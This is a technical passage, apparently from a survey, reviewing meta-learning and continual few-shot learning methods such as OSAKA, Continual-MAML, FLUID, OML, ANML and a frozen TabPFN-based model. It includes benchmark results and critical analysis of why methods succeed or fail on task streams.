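Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, study systems that keep learning after deployment, such as a robot that trains in a factory and then works in people's homes, where some of its tasks are new. They provide a full meta-training set, which the streams in the previous section lacked, and measure how much it helps once the tasks change.

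### The OSAKA stream

OSAKA is a procedure for testing models after deployment. The model first trains on tasks from one source. It then faces a stream of 10,000 steps, each of which goes as follows:

1. With probability α, the current task continues. Otherwise the stream switches to another task, and the model gets no signal that this has happened.
2. A small batch of images from the current task arrives, and the model classifies them.
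3. The model receives the correct labels and may change its weights.

About half of the stream comes from the pre-training source and a quarter from each of two new sources. Old tasks can return. The score is the average accuracy of all predictions made during the stream, whereas most continual learning studies test the final model on every task. Forgetting a rare task therefore lowers the score only slightly. Caccia and colleagues consider such forgetting realistic because it frees capacity for tasks that come up more often.

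A task lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, which is 50 steps at α = 0.98 and 10 steps at α = 0.90. Tasks therefore switch less often when α is higher, although one table caption in the paper reverses this.

Labels mean different things in different tasks, so the first prediction after a switch is usually a guess. In tasks with four classes, a model that guessed on the first batch of every task and made no other mistakes would score 98.5% at α = 0.98 and 92.5% at α = 0.90.

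### MAML with a frozen starting point

The clearest results come from Synbols, a generator of character images in many alphabets and fonts. Each task has four symbols with four examples of each. Caccia and colleagues pre-trained models to recognise the characters of one alphabet. The stream then mixed tasks from this alphabet, tasks from a new alphabet, and tasks in which the model had to sort familiar characters by font.

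Their MAML baseline keeps the starting weights from pre-training. At every step it adapts them to the latest batch and uses the adapted weights to classify the next batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at α = 0.98 except in the last column.

| Method | Familiar alphabet | New alphabet | Fonts | Total | Total at α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no pre-training | 63.7 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 59.6 | 27.5 |
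| MAML with frozen starting weights | 90.3 | 65.7 | 37.9 | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| Continual-MAML, no pre-training | 79.4 | 76.3 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 61.2 |
| Continual-MAML, pre-trained | 86.6 | 78.2 | 60.9 | 78.4 | 73.3 |
| Continual-MAML, pre-trained, with both added mechanisms | 93.4 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 86.3 | 76.3 |

MAML did very well on the alphabet it knew and much worse on the new one. On fonts, meta-training was worse than no preparation. MAML scored 37.9%, while a network that started from random weights and trained on each batch as it arrived scored 50.7%. Pre-training probably produced features that ignore the font, because those help to recognise a letter in any font. This is an example in an image network of the mismatched prior described in the theory section. ANIL, a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer, did even better on the familiar alphabet (91.3%) but worse on fonts (33.2%).

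The untrained network wins only when tasks last long enough. With 16 images per step, an average task at α = 0.98 supplies 800 labelled images, which is no longer low-shot learning. At α = 0.90 it supplies 160, and the untrained network's accuracy on fonts falls to 26.9%, barely better than guessing, while MAML scores 40.4%. When a task is short, even a badly matched starting point is better than a random one. MAML gains nothing from longer tasks because it adapts only to the latest batch.

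MAML's overall lead also depends on how much of the stream is familiar. At α = 0.98, all of its advantage came from the familiar half of the stream. On the two unfamiliar kinds of task, it averaged 51.8%, compared with 55.1% for the untrained network.

### How Continual-MAML works

Continual-MAML, the method that Caccia and colleagues propose, goes on improving the starting weights after deployment. It keeps two sets of weights: the starting weights φ and the current task's weights θ. The full version handles each batch like this:

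1. Classify the batch with θ, receive the labels and compute the loss.
2. Adapt a copy of φ to the same batch with one gradient step, and compute the copy's loss.
3. If θ does about as well as the copy, assume that the task is continuing. Take another gradient step on θ and add the batch to a buffer.
4. If the loss of θ exceeds the copy's loss by at least a threshold γ, assume that the task has changed. Use the buffered batches from the finished task to improve φ by a MAML step, with some of them as the support set and others as the query set. Then empty the buffer and adapt the new φ to the current batch, which gives the next θ.

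The comparison in step 2 favours the copy, which has just trained on the batch used to score it, so γ has to be large enough to offset this advantage. The buffer holds only data from the current task, and memory use doesn't grow with the stream.

The full version adds two mechanisms to the basic one. *Update modulation* shrinks the change to φ when the loss on the finished task is low, because the model has little to learn from a familiar task. *Prolonged adaptation* continues training θ in step 3. Without it, the method returns to φ after every batch, as MAML does, and uses each batch as the support set for the next.

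The basic version scored 74.4% with no pre-training, more than frozen MAML with pre-training (71.2%), so the stream replaced a meta-training set, and the method stored no old tasks. But the stream contained 160,000 labelled images, about four times as many as the training classes of miniImageNet, and its tasks came from sources that kept returning. The step sizes also came from trial runs on other streams of the same kind, which a learner with a single stream would not have. When tasks were short, at α = 0.90, the version without pre-training scored eight points below frozen MAML. Pre-training raised Continual-MAML's accuracy by 4.0 points at α = 0.98 and 12.1 at α = 0.90, so a meta-training set helped most when each task had the least data.

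Adding update modulation and prolonged adaptation together raised the total at α = 0.98 from 78.4% to 86.3%. Update modulation alone lowered it to 74.8%, with large differences between runs. Prolonged adaptation, which keeps training the model on a task for as long as the task lasts, then added 11.5 points.

Caccia and colleagues also tested a version that protects against forgetting with Bayesian gradient descent, which slows changes to weights that have low uncertainty. Removing this protection improved the results in five of six experiments and cut computation by 80%. When old tasks return in the stream, the model soon gets a chance to relearn any it has forgotten.

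### Photographs and less unfamiliar tasks

Caccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tiered-ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into broad categories. They pre-trained models on 20 categories and introduced 14 others in a stream of 20,000 steps. They treated eight of those 14 as properly out of distribution.

| Method | Total, α = 0.98 | Total, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no pre-training | 44.5 | 22.7 |
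| MAML with frozen starting weights | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Continual-MAML, no pre-training | 61.4 | 53.7 |
| Continual-MAML, pre-trained | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| The same with update modulation | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| The same with both mechanisms | 69.1 | 53.4 |

Pre-training again helped Continual-MAML by 4.1 points when tasks were short, but it lowered the total by 2.3 points when they were long. The basic method seems to have learned about as much from a long stream of photographs as it could have from the meta-training set. Pre-training did not help on a third stream either, which was made of handwritten characters, digits and pictures of clothing.

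At α = 0.90, frozen MAML had the highest total, which Caccia and colleagues attribute to its stability. It led Continual-MAML with update modulation by less than one point, and was slightly behind on the out-of-distribution categories, at 58.0% against 59.9%. Prolonged adaptation now lowered the average to 53.4% and raised the standard deviation between runs from 0.3 to 6.4 points, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong.

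Frozen MAML lost much less accuracy on these unfamiliar tasks than on fonts. At α = 0.98, its accuracy fell four points, from 61.4% on familiar categories to 57.3% on out-of-distribution ones, whereas on Synbols it fell 52 points between the familiar alphabet and fonts. Both cases count as "out of distribution", but that label is a poor guide to how far accuracy will fall. New kinds of object can still be recognized by the features that distinguish objects in photographs, but sorting by font depends on features the network had learned to ignore during pre-training, even though the images had not changed.

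### FLUID: a stream with a growing number of classes

In OSAKA, every task has a small, fixed number of classes. *FLUID* (Wallingford, Kusupati and colleagues, 2020) drops both this restriction and the division into tasks. Models first train on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. They then receive about 90,000 other photographs from 1,000 classes, of which 250 were in the pre-training data and 750 are new. Some classes appear hundreds of times and others only a few.

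Photographs arrive one at a time, and the model must classify each as one of the classes it has seen so far or as a new class. It then receives the correct label and may store the image. It can retrain at any time on any of the data received so far, but the benchmark reports the total computation. A class is a one-shot problem when it has just appeared and may be a 200-shot problem later.

The most informative baseline is *nearest class mean*. It classifies by essentially the same rule as a prototypical network, but its features come from ordinary training on ImageNet. This table gives percentage accuracy on one of the test streams.

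| Method | Layers | Training before the stream | All images | New classes with few images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 | Meta-training | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Prototypical network | 4 | Meta-training | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Prototypical network | 18 | Meta-training | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Nearest class mean | 18 | Ordinary | 48.6 | 31.7 |
| Meta-Baseline | 18 | Ordinary, then meta-training | 47.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 18 | Ordinary | 53.8 | 23.6 |
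| Exemplar Tuning | 18 | Ordinary | 58.2 | 27.9 |

Both meta-learning methods ended more than 30 points below nearest class mean. They did badly even on new classes with at most 50 images, where few-shot methods should have an advantage.

### Is meta-training at fault?

MAML may have done poorly because it was designed for small networks, and Wallingford and colleagues ran it only with four layers. Network size does not explain the prototypical network's poor result. With 18 layers, the same size as the baseline, it was 37 points worse than the baseline and also worse than its own four-layer version. Since the prototypical network and the baseline differ only in how their features were learned, Wallingford and colleagues conclude that meta-training prevents deeper networks from generalising. They also point to Meta-Baseline, which adds a phase of meta-training to an ordinarily trained network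 and ends up slightly less accurate than the network without it.

But the additional meta-training phase in Meta-Baseline lowered its score by only 1.0 point overall and 4.2 points on new classes with few images. If practice at few-shot tasks ruined a deep network's features, the loss should have been much larger. The big difference is between networks that had ordinary training on ImageNet and those that did not.

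Ordinary training makes the network distinguish 1,000 classes at once, while an episode contains only a few. Suppose each class has one other class that closely resembles it. When a class appears in a 5-way episode drawn from the 1,000, the probability that its lookalike also appears is 4/999, or 0.4%. In a 30-way episode it is 2.9%. A network trained on such episodes therefore seldom has to make the hard distinctions that a 1,000-way classifier must make all the time.

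A high score in small tasks can hide this weakness. Suppose the correct class beats each rival with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. Accuracy would be 0.999⁴ = 99.6% with five classes and 0.999⁹⁹⁹ = 37% with 1,000. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why a 5-way result is a poor guide to accuracy on a stream in which classes accumulate. Snell and colleagues found that 20-way training works better than 5-way training, which fits the same explanation.

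FLUID reveals a fault in meta-training as researchers usually practise it, and the small number of classes per episode is a more likely cause than the small networks. The main comparison doesn't include an 18-layer network meta-trained on episodes of several hundred classes, which would show whether larger episodes solve the problem. Such episodes would also make meta-training much more like ordinary training, and move it further from what a low-shot stream could supply.

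The winning methods rely on labelled data too. When Wallingford and colleagues used features from MoCo, a method that learns from images without labels, nearest class mean scored 22.9% instead of 48.6%. Their Exemplar Tuning method represents a class by the mean of its features plus a correction learned by gradient descent. The mean works as soon as a class has one example, and the correction improves as examples accumulate. On new classes with more than 50 images, Exemplar Tuning scored 48.9%, compared with 42.4% for the mean alone. On new classes with fewer images, the mean alone was still better.

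Two methods designed to reduce forgetting scored below fine-tuning the last layer on fixed features. Elastic weight consolidation reached 50.4%, and learning without forgetting, a distillation method, reached 48.8%. Wallingford and colleagues infer that large-scale pre-training almost eliminates catastrophic forgetting in this setting. They expect this conclusion to fail when the stream looks nothing like the pre-training data, as with shuffled pixels. The Synbols results support that expectation, since the method with fixed features failed on fonts.

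### Forgetting how to learn

OSAKA and FLUID both supply all the pre-training data at once. An organisation might instead obtain its meta-training data in stages, such as drawings one year and photographs the next. Standard meta-learning does not test the effect of this because, as *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) points out, it measures only accuracy on the test tasks.

Yap, Ritter and Barber (2020), in *Bayesian Online Meta-Learning with Laplace Approximation*, ran MAML on three datasets in succession: handwritten characters from Omniglot, sketches from the game "Quick, Draw!", and photographs from CIFAR-100. Throughout, they tested the model on 5-way 1-shot tasks with unseen classes from each dataset. The change from characters to sketches caused little forgetting, but accuracy on both fell noticeably after the change to photographs.

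This differs from the forgetting in earlier sections because the model's starting weights had moved to a place from which characters are hard to learn. The model could not have forgotten the test characters, since it had never seen them before. It could also adapt to labelled examples of them before each test.

The remedy by Yap and colleagues treats the starting weights as an uncertain quantity. Under Bayes' rule, what the learner believes about them after a new dataset depends on the new data and on what it believed before. If a normal distribution with mean v describes the earlier belief, training on the next dataset amounts to this problem:

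minimise (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ(Uᵢ(w)) + ½ (w − v)ᵀ Λ (w − v).

The sum is MAML's usual loss. The other term is the elastic weight consolidation penalty, applied to the outer loop with the matrix Λ in place of the importance values. After each dataset, the method replaces v with the new solution and Λ with Λ + λH, where H is the curvature of the new loss and λ is a setting the user chooses. Unlike the original importance values, H includes interactions between weights in the same layer. Storage stays constant as more datasets arrive.

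To see the effect of λ, suppose a model has one weight w, whose best value is 0 for the old dataset and 1 for the new one. If the two losses have equal curvature, the penalty has λ times the curvature of the new loss, and the solution is w = 1/(1 + λ). The weight moves to 0.5 when λ = 1, to 0.91 when λ = 0.1, and to 0.99 when λ = 0.01.

The experiments followed this pattern. With λ = 1, the model remembered the old datasets but learned new ones badly, and with λ = 0.01 it learned the new ones well but forgot the old. A value of 0.1 gave the best compromise, preventing most of the forgetting but slightly lowering accuracy on photographs. In a longer sequence of five datasets, the best value was 100. The two sets of experiments estimate curvature differently, so these values are not directly comparable, but they suggest that users have to tune λ for each application, and a learner partway through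 an endless stream cannot start again to try other values.

In a related method from the same work, the constraint built up mainly in the first two layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. Uncertainty in those layers' weights kept falling as datasets accumulated, but it stayed high for most of the last convolutional layer.

Yap and colleagues' method requires each dataset to be complete before meta-training on it begins. They consider tasks that arrive one at a time an unsolved problem for their approach, because the uncertainty estimate would have to stay accurate and still leave room for improvement. The method therefore preserves the benefit of several meta-training sets but still requires them.

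### Six domains and unmarked transitions

In *Meta Learning on a Sequence of Imbalanced Domains with Difficulty Awareness*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2021) measured the same kind of forgetting on a longer sequence. They meta-trained models on sketches, miniImageNet, Omniglot, birds, aircraft and product logos in turn, with no signal marking the change from one domain to the next. The logos took up 24,000 of the 41,000 training steps, while three of the domains had only 2,000 each. The table shows percentage accuracy on new 5-way 5-shot tasks, averaged over all six domains.

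| Training | Prototypical network | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| One domain after another | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| The same, with a random sample of old tasks | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| The same, with a balanced selection of old tasks | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| All domains together | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| A separate model for each domain | 72.2 | 69.7 |

Sharing one model among six domains lowered the prototypical network's score by 3.6 points, and learning the domains in sequence lowered it by another 20.4. The network kept changing its features, so it lost the protection against forgetting that fixed features give.

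Wang and colleagues devised the balanced selection, which keeps more tasks from small or difficult domains than a random sample would. A random sample of the stream consists mostly of logos, with only about 5% from each of the short domains. With a buffer of 300 small batches of tasks, the balanced selection recovers 12.2 of the 20.4 points.

To balance the buffer, the method has to identify which tasks belong to the same domain. Wang and colleagues first tried to detect a new domain from a jump in the loss, as Continual-MAML does with tasks. This was inadequate because few-shot tasks vary so much in difficulty that the loss jumps even within a domain. They instead compare the features of recent tasks with those of the tasks just before them, and report a change when the difference is unusually large for the stream so far. Detecting switches from a jump in the loss works well in OSAKA, probably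 because a switch there usually changes what the labels mean and makes the old classifier useless immediately.

*Meta-Learning with Less Forgetting on Large-Scale Non-Stationary Task Distributions* (2022) later found forgetting of similar size on a sequence of six image datasets ending with miniImageNet and aircraft. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, prototypical networks reached 39.1% accuracy, methods that protect against forgetting reached about 51%, and the paper's own method, which also learns from unlabelled images, reached 55.4%.

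### Separating the failures

A meta-trained model can fail in a stream for four reasons. Each row of the table compares accuracy with and without a change that addresses one of them. The rows come from different benchmarks, so the differences in accuracy cannot be ranked by size across rows.

| Failure | Example | Accuracy | After which change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | Frozen MAML on fonts | 37.9 | Update the starting weights during the stream | 60.9 |
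| Unannounced boundaries | Continual-MAML returns to its starting weights after each batch | 74.8 | Detect the boundary and keep training until then | 86.3 |
| A growing number of classes | 18-layer prototypical network on FLUID | 11.1 | Replace meta-training with ordinary training | 48.6 |
| Forgetting at the meta level | Prototypical network on six domains | 48.2 | Replay a balanced selection of old tasks | 60.4 |

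Updating a meta-trained model can improve its accuracy on new domains but reduce it on familiar ones. When Continual-MAML began to update the starting weights, accuracy on fonts rose by 23.0 points, while accuracy on the familiar alphabet fell by 3.7. This trade-off was worthwhile in OSAKA, where half of the stream refreshed the model's knowledge of the familiar alphabet. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, old domains never returned, and the prototypical network lost 20 points when it was similarly free to change.

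When task boundaries are unannounced, most of the harm comes after the switch. At α = 0.98, a wrong guess at the start of each task lowers the score by at most 1.5 points. Continual-MAML lost far more because a learner that cannot detect whether the task is continuing must either discard what it has just learned or risk training on a mixture of tasks. The problem also affects reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *TIMRL* (2025), tasks change at random within an episode, and the established meta-learning method PEARL could not learn to complete them. The suggested explanation is that PEARL describes the current task with a single normal distribution, which is too simple for a mixture of different tasks.

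More recent benchmarks keep this difficulty and leave less time to adapt. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark of 120 poker hands against five successive kinds of opponent, one of which stays for only ten hands. The OSAKA paper had already given an opponent's strategy in a game as an example of a hidden task. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) gives language models up to 15 tasks in a row without labeling the tasks or marking the boundaries between them.

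Replay remains effective against forgetting at the meta level. Without earlier patients' data, the heart models in *CoMetaPNS* learned the current patient about as well as they did with it, but became much worse at the earlier ones. The full method, which combines replay with a way of grouping data by patient, matched a model meta-trained on all patients together.

A method can prevent forgetting without learning new tasks any faster. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one network to learn the current task quickly and another to accumulate knowledge from all tasks. On a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method reached an average performance of 0.87 with almost no forgetting, while plain fine-tuning reached 0.07. Its forward transfer, which measures how much earlier tasks help with later ones compared with starting each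 task afresh, was 0.004 (standard error 0.022).

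## Experiments that meta-train a model to learn continually

MAML tests the model on each task separately, so its training does not penalise forgetting. Meta-continual learning instead trains the model on whole streams, then tests it on everything each stream contained. The meta-training set must therefore contain enough classes to build long streams.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, divide a network into two parts. The early layers, with weights r, turn an image into features, and the last layers, with weights w, turn the features into a prediction. Their method, online-aware meta-learning (OML), repeats the following round:

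1. Draw a sequence of classes from the meta-training set, with all the images of one class before any of the next.
2. Go through the sequence once, taking a gradient step on w after every image. Leave r alone.
3. Measure the loss of the final network on images from the whole sequence, including the earliest classes.
4. Change r and the starting value of w in the direction that would have made this loss smaller.

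In symbols, the inner loop takes k steps

wⱼ = wⱼ₋₁ − α∇ℓⱼ(wⱼ₋₁, r),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on image j and the gradient concerns w only. The outer loop looks for the r and w₀ that

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(wₖ, r),

where Lᵢ is the loss on everything in practice sequence i.

A short calculation shows what kind of features this objective favours. A step on image j changes the loss on an earlier image i by about −α∇ℓᵢ·∇ℓⱼ. If w is a single linear layer that outputs probabilities, the product of the gradients is

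∇ℓᵢ·∇ℓⱼ = [(pᵢ − yᵢ)·(pⱼ − yⱼ)] × [hᵢ·hⱼ],

where h stands for the features of an image, p for the predicted probabilities and y for the true label, written as a list of zeros and a one. Take two classes and a network that gives each a probability of 0.5. For images of different classes, the first bracket is −0.5, so learning one class raises the loss on the other by 0.5α(hᵢ·hⱼ). In a network whose features are never negative, this damage disappears only if the two images activate no feature in common. For images of the same class the bracket is +0.5, and shared features help.

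The outer loop should therefore move different classes onto different features, and it did. After OML training, an image activated 3.8% of the features on average, compared with 38% after ordinary pre-training, and every feature responded to at least one image. Javed and White did not explicitly train for sparsity. A method that did reached 4.9%, but 14% of its features never activated.

### Results on 50 characters

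The main tests use Omniglot, with 963 characters for meta-training and 660 for testing. A practice sequence has 200 characters with five images each, for a total of 1,000 gradient steps. Differentiating through all of them takes too much computation, so Javed and White approximate the objective by differentiating through at most five steps at a time. Six convolutional layers compute the features, and two more layers learn online.

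The table gives accuracy in per cent after a stream of 50 new characters with 15 training images each. The results in all three columns are based on the same 963 characters.

| Learning during the stream | Ordinary pre-training, all layers learn | Ordinary pre-training, fixed features | OML, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time, in order | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 5.1 | 18.7 | 64.4 |
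| The same with a replay buffer of 200 images | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
| Images in random order | 54.0 | 54.3 | 75.1 |

Presenting the images in random order removes most of the forgetting. OML's features beat ordinary fixed features by 20.8 points when the order is random and by 43.5 points when the images are in order. About half of the 43.5-point advantage therefore comes from features that suit learning in a single pass, and the rest from less interference between characters. Elastic weight consolidation adds nothing to OML, presumably because little interference is left to prevent.

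Javed and White also trained features on ordinary 5-way 5-shot tasks. A network using these features did as well as one using OML's when it could go through shuffled images five times, but it forgot more when the images came in order. Training on few examples evidently doesn't prepare a network for sequences as well as training on sequences does. Learning only a starting point for all the weights, as MAML does, also worked poorly in their tests.

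### Gates and 600 characters

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) adds a second network that looks at each image and produces a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every feature in the main network. The main network multiplies each feature by its gate. A feature with a gate near 0 has almost no influence on the prediction, and the weights attached to it hardly change, because their gradient is proportional to the gated feature. The method is called ANML, for "a neuromodulated meta-learning algorithm", after the chemical signals that regulate brain activity.

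Meta-training on full sequences of 600 characters would be impractical, so Beaulieu and colleagues train ANML with a shortcut from OML. In each round, the network learns a single character in 20 steps, with one image per step. The outer loop scores it on those 20 images and on a "remember set" of 64 random images from all the meta-training characters. Over 20,000 rounds, the outer loop scores 1.68 million images.

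During the test, the gates and convolutional layers stayed fixed and only the last layer learned. The network saw 15 images of each of 600 new characters, one character after another and each image once, for a total of 9,000 steps. ANML then classified 63.8% of held-out images correctly, compared with 0.17% for random guessing. It reached 71% when the same images came in random order, so training on them in sequence reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth. OML reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer learned. A network with ordinary pre-training on the same 963 characters ended at about 1%.

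Beaulieu and colleagues also report that a network with no earlier training reached 61.8%, close to the 63.8% with meta-training, when it could go through the same 9,000 images 20 times in random order. The images therefore contained most of the necessary information, and meta-training mainly enabled the network to extract it in one ordered pass. In a separate analysis, the researchers classified test images by their five nearest neighbours among the training images, using ANML's gated features, and got 81.1%. If this covered the same 600 characters, as it seems to, storing the features and comparing them works much better than training a last layer on them, but it requires keeping a record of every example, which the gradient method avoids.

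### Longer streams and unfrozen layers

The test stream was 450 times as long as a single rehearsal. The shortcut seems to transfer to long streams because it penalises the model for forgetting any of the other characters when it learns a new one. If learning each character causes little forgetting, the model may still remember most of the earlier ones after learning 600.

But this success depended on knowing the length of the stream. Beaulieu and colleagues searched for the best step size separately for each length from 10 to 600 characters, and a learner in an endless stream has no length to tune for. The best number of layers to train also changed with length. OML did better with two on streams of up to 150 characters and with one on streams of 300 or more.

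The protection against forgetting also comes mostly from the fixed layers. When ANML's whole main network could learn during the test, accuracy on 600 characters fell from 63.8% to 31.5%. When the last layer of the gate network could learn as well, it fell to 24.7%. OML's accuracy dropped below 1% when just one convolutional layer could learn. ANML's 31.5% is still far better than an ordinary network's accuracy, so some of the protection remains. But neither method trains a network to change its features without much forgetting, which a stream of unfamiliar images would require.

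### A benchmark with four kinds of sequence

*Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning* tests existing few-shot methods on much shorter sequences. A sequence consists of up to ten support sets, each with one image from each of five classes. The final test covers everything in the sequence. There are four types:

- **New samples.** The same five classes return in every support set with new images.
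- **New classes.** Every support set brings five new classes with labels of their own, so that ten sets make a 50-way problem.
- **New classes with overwriting.** Every support set brings five new classes but reuses the same five labels. After ten sets, each label covers ten unrelated classes.
- **New classes with new samples.** The classes change only after every few support sets.

The learner has to delete each support set before it sees the next. It may keep whatever it has derived from the images, and the benchmark reports the size of this memory as a fraction of the size of the images. A learner that stores 1,600 features for each 64 × 64 colour photograph, which has 12,288 values, would score 0.13 if features and pixel values were stored at the same precision. This rule is looser than Le and colleagues' strict setting.

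The benchmark uses Omniglot and a new dataset, SlimageNet64, which has 200 small photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SlimageNet64's 700 training classes are mostly living things, and its 200 test classes are largely inanimate objects. The meta-learning methods were trained on 125,000 sequences. The table shows percentage accuracy after ten support sets. Guessing would give 2% in the new-classes column and 20% in the others.

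| Method | Characters, new classes | Photographs, new classes | Characters, overwriting | Photographs, overwriting | Photographs, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 3.1 | 2.7 | 22.3 | 20.7 | 24.4 |
| Prototypical network | 83.7 | 12.3 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 43.7 |
| MAML++, small network | 11.3 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 20.8 | 43.0 |
| MAML++, large network | 85.6 | 14.4 | 86.4 | 25.7 | 75.6 |
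| Self-Critique and Adapt (SCA) | 86.1 | 14.6 | 87.3 | 26.3 | 77.4 |

MAML++ is an improved version of MAML. Its large variant and SCA both combine learned features with gradient steps, and the paper attributes their success to this combination. They also use a bigger and more modern network than the other methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the combination from that of the network. Prototypical networks perform nearly as well on new classes with about a hundredth of the memory and computation, but they fail when labels are overwritten because a single average cannot represent ten unrelated classes.

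Two of the results look like artefacts. A prototypical network recognised 41.8% of photographs after one image per class and only 43.7% after ten, probably because it did not combine its prototypes across support sets. Averaging ten images should help much more. On characters with both new classes and new samples, the three best methods all scored 48 to 50%, whether the sequence had 10 classes or 20. The same methods scored at least 83% on 50 new classes, which suggests a problem with how the test assigned labels.

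The best method recognised only one photograph in seven among 50 new classes. Few-shot learning with one image per class is hard even without forgetting. SCA scored 46.6% on a single support set, where forgetting cannot occur.

### A walk through simulated rooms

*Wandering Within a World* (Ren, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2020) tests the learner at every step, whereas the experiments above separate learning from testing. The setting is meant to resemble a home robot's. The dataset, RoamingRooms, comes from scans of 90 indoor environments. A simulated agent walks at random, and each frame highlights one object. The model must identify the object or answer "new", and then usually receives the label. A sequence has up to 100 frames and 40 objects. Rooms and objects recur, and in 30% of cases the next frame shows the same object.

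Meta-training uses whole walks through 60 of the 90 environments, and testing uses 20 others. The memory starts empty on each walk, and meta-training updates the model once, at the end of the walk. The dataset contains over 7,000 distinct objects, which Ren and colleagues consider enough for meta-learning.

The contextual prototypical memory model keeps one prototype per object and updates it as examples arrive. It outputs "new" when an image is too far from every prototype. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, sets this distance threshold and adjusts the features to the current surroundings.

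The scores here are average precision, which measures how well a model tells known objects from new ones and names the known ones correctly. The model scored 89.1 in the rooms, against 86.0 for the same prototypes without the recurrent network. OML scored 76.3 in its original form and 88.0 with an improved classifier. On a similar stream of handwritten characters, plain prototypes scored 90.5 and the improved OML scored 86.9. Continuing to train weights during the stream brought at most a small advantage over averaging features, which is consistent with the nearest-neighbour result for ANML.

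The recurrent network helps most with recent memories. On the character stream, after a single labelled example, the full model recognised 96.1% of characters whose label it had last seen one or two steps earlier, compared with 88.8% for plain prototypes. After 51 to 100 steps, the figures were 84.6% and 81.1%. On ImageNet photographs, plain prototypes were more accurate than the full model at longer intervals. Ren and colleagues suggest that fluctuations in the recurrent network disturb older prototypes. No sequence was longer than 150 images, so it is unclear how well the model would work on a walk lasting days.

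### A frozen model that reads its memory

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, change none of their model's weights during the stream. The model stores a few labelled examples of each new class or domain and reads all of them every time it makes a prediction.

The last stage is TabPFN, an existing prior-data fitted network that takes a small table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. Such networks train on many datasets drawn from a chosen distribution, predicting a held-out label in each from the remaining rows. The prediction loss is lowest when the predictions match those of Bayesian inference for that distribution, so the trained network approximates Bayesian inference in a single forward pass. Language models do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

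TabPFN stays frozen throughout. Narayanan and colleagues meta-train an encoder that turns each image into a row of 16 numbers, taking the other stored images into account. It practises on three kinds of episode:

- In **rule episodes** (42%), a random function of the image's visible traits sets the labels. The same letter gets different labels in different episodes, so the model has to work out their meaning from the stored examples.
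- In **shift episodes** (40%), the labels keep their meaning but smooth distortions change the images, as a new domain would.
- In the remaining 18%, the label is simply the class.

A second loss makes the 16 numbers predict human-chosen concepts, such as whether a letter contains a loop or a diagonal stroke. The stream needs no concept labels.

For the digit experiments, the model was meta-trained on 31,200 images of handwritten letters. One stream then introduced the ten digits two at a time. Another showed all ten digits at five angles from 0 to 60 degrees. In the third stream, the model diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays from four hospitals in turn. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all steps of the stream. For X-rays it is balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

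| Method | Weights change | Digits in pairs | Rotated digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model | No | 79.4 | 78.9 | 74.9 |
| TabPFN with ImageNet features | No | 63.8 | 78.5 | 66.8 |
| DER++, a replay method | Yes | 74.9 | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| InfLoRA, which adds small trainable parts to a pre-trained network | Yes | 71.4 | 95.8 | 81.4 |

On the stream that presents digits in pairs, the new model performed best with only five labelled images per digit, 50 in all, while DER++ trained on 1,000 per digit. Few results in this field come closer to low-shot learning on a stream. On the other two streams, the methods that trained on all the data performed better than the new model.

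Narayanan and colleagues write that their model forgets least in every setting, but in their results another method had a lower forgetting score on each of the three streams. On the stream that introduced digits in pairs, their model lost 7.2 points on earlier digits, while InfLoRA lost 5.8.

A frozen model can lose accuracy on old classes because new ones compete with them. In one run, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 fell from 80% to 56% when 6 and 7 were added. Of the 108 images that the model now got wrong, 92 were 2s that it mistook for 7s. The concepts it read from these images had barely changed. Some 2s had always resembled a 7, but this caused no errors until 7 became a possible answer.

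The store of examples is also a limitation because it grows with every step, which Le and colleagues' strict setting would not allow. The model had between 8 and 56 stored examples at a time during meta-training, and 250 by the end of the rotated stream. Accuracy on earlier angles still rose by 3.7 points on average, so a store over four times the largest used in meta-training did no visible harm. The number of classes is a stricter limit, because the version of TabPFN in this model supports at most ten and the digit stream uses all ten.

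### Prior data for the rehearsal

Supporters of this approach regard earlier data as a normal part of the problem. In *Continual Few-Shot Learning with Adversarial Class Storage*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2022) include a meta-training set in their definition of continual few-shot learning, which they consider more realistic and closer to how people learn. The workshop version of *Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning* mentions online shops that adapt to each customer and robots that learn from a few demonstrations. A shop usually has records of other customers, and a robot's manufacturer can collect demonstrations before selling it. Son and colleagues count pre-training on ImageNet as meta-learning in a broad sense, because it also extracts general knowledge from data that precede the main task. By that definition, few deployed systems start without a meta-training set.

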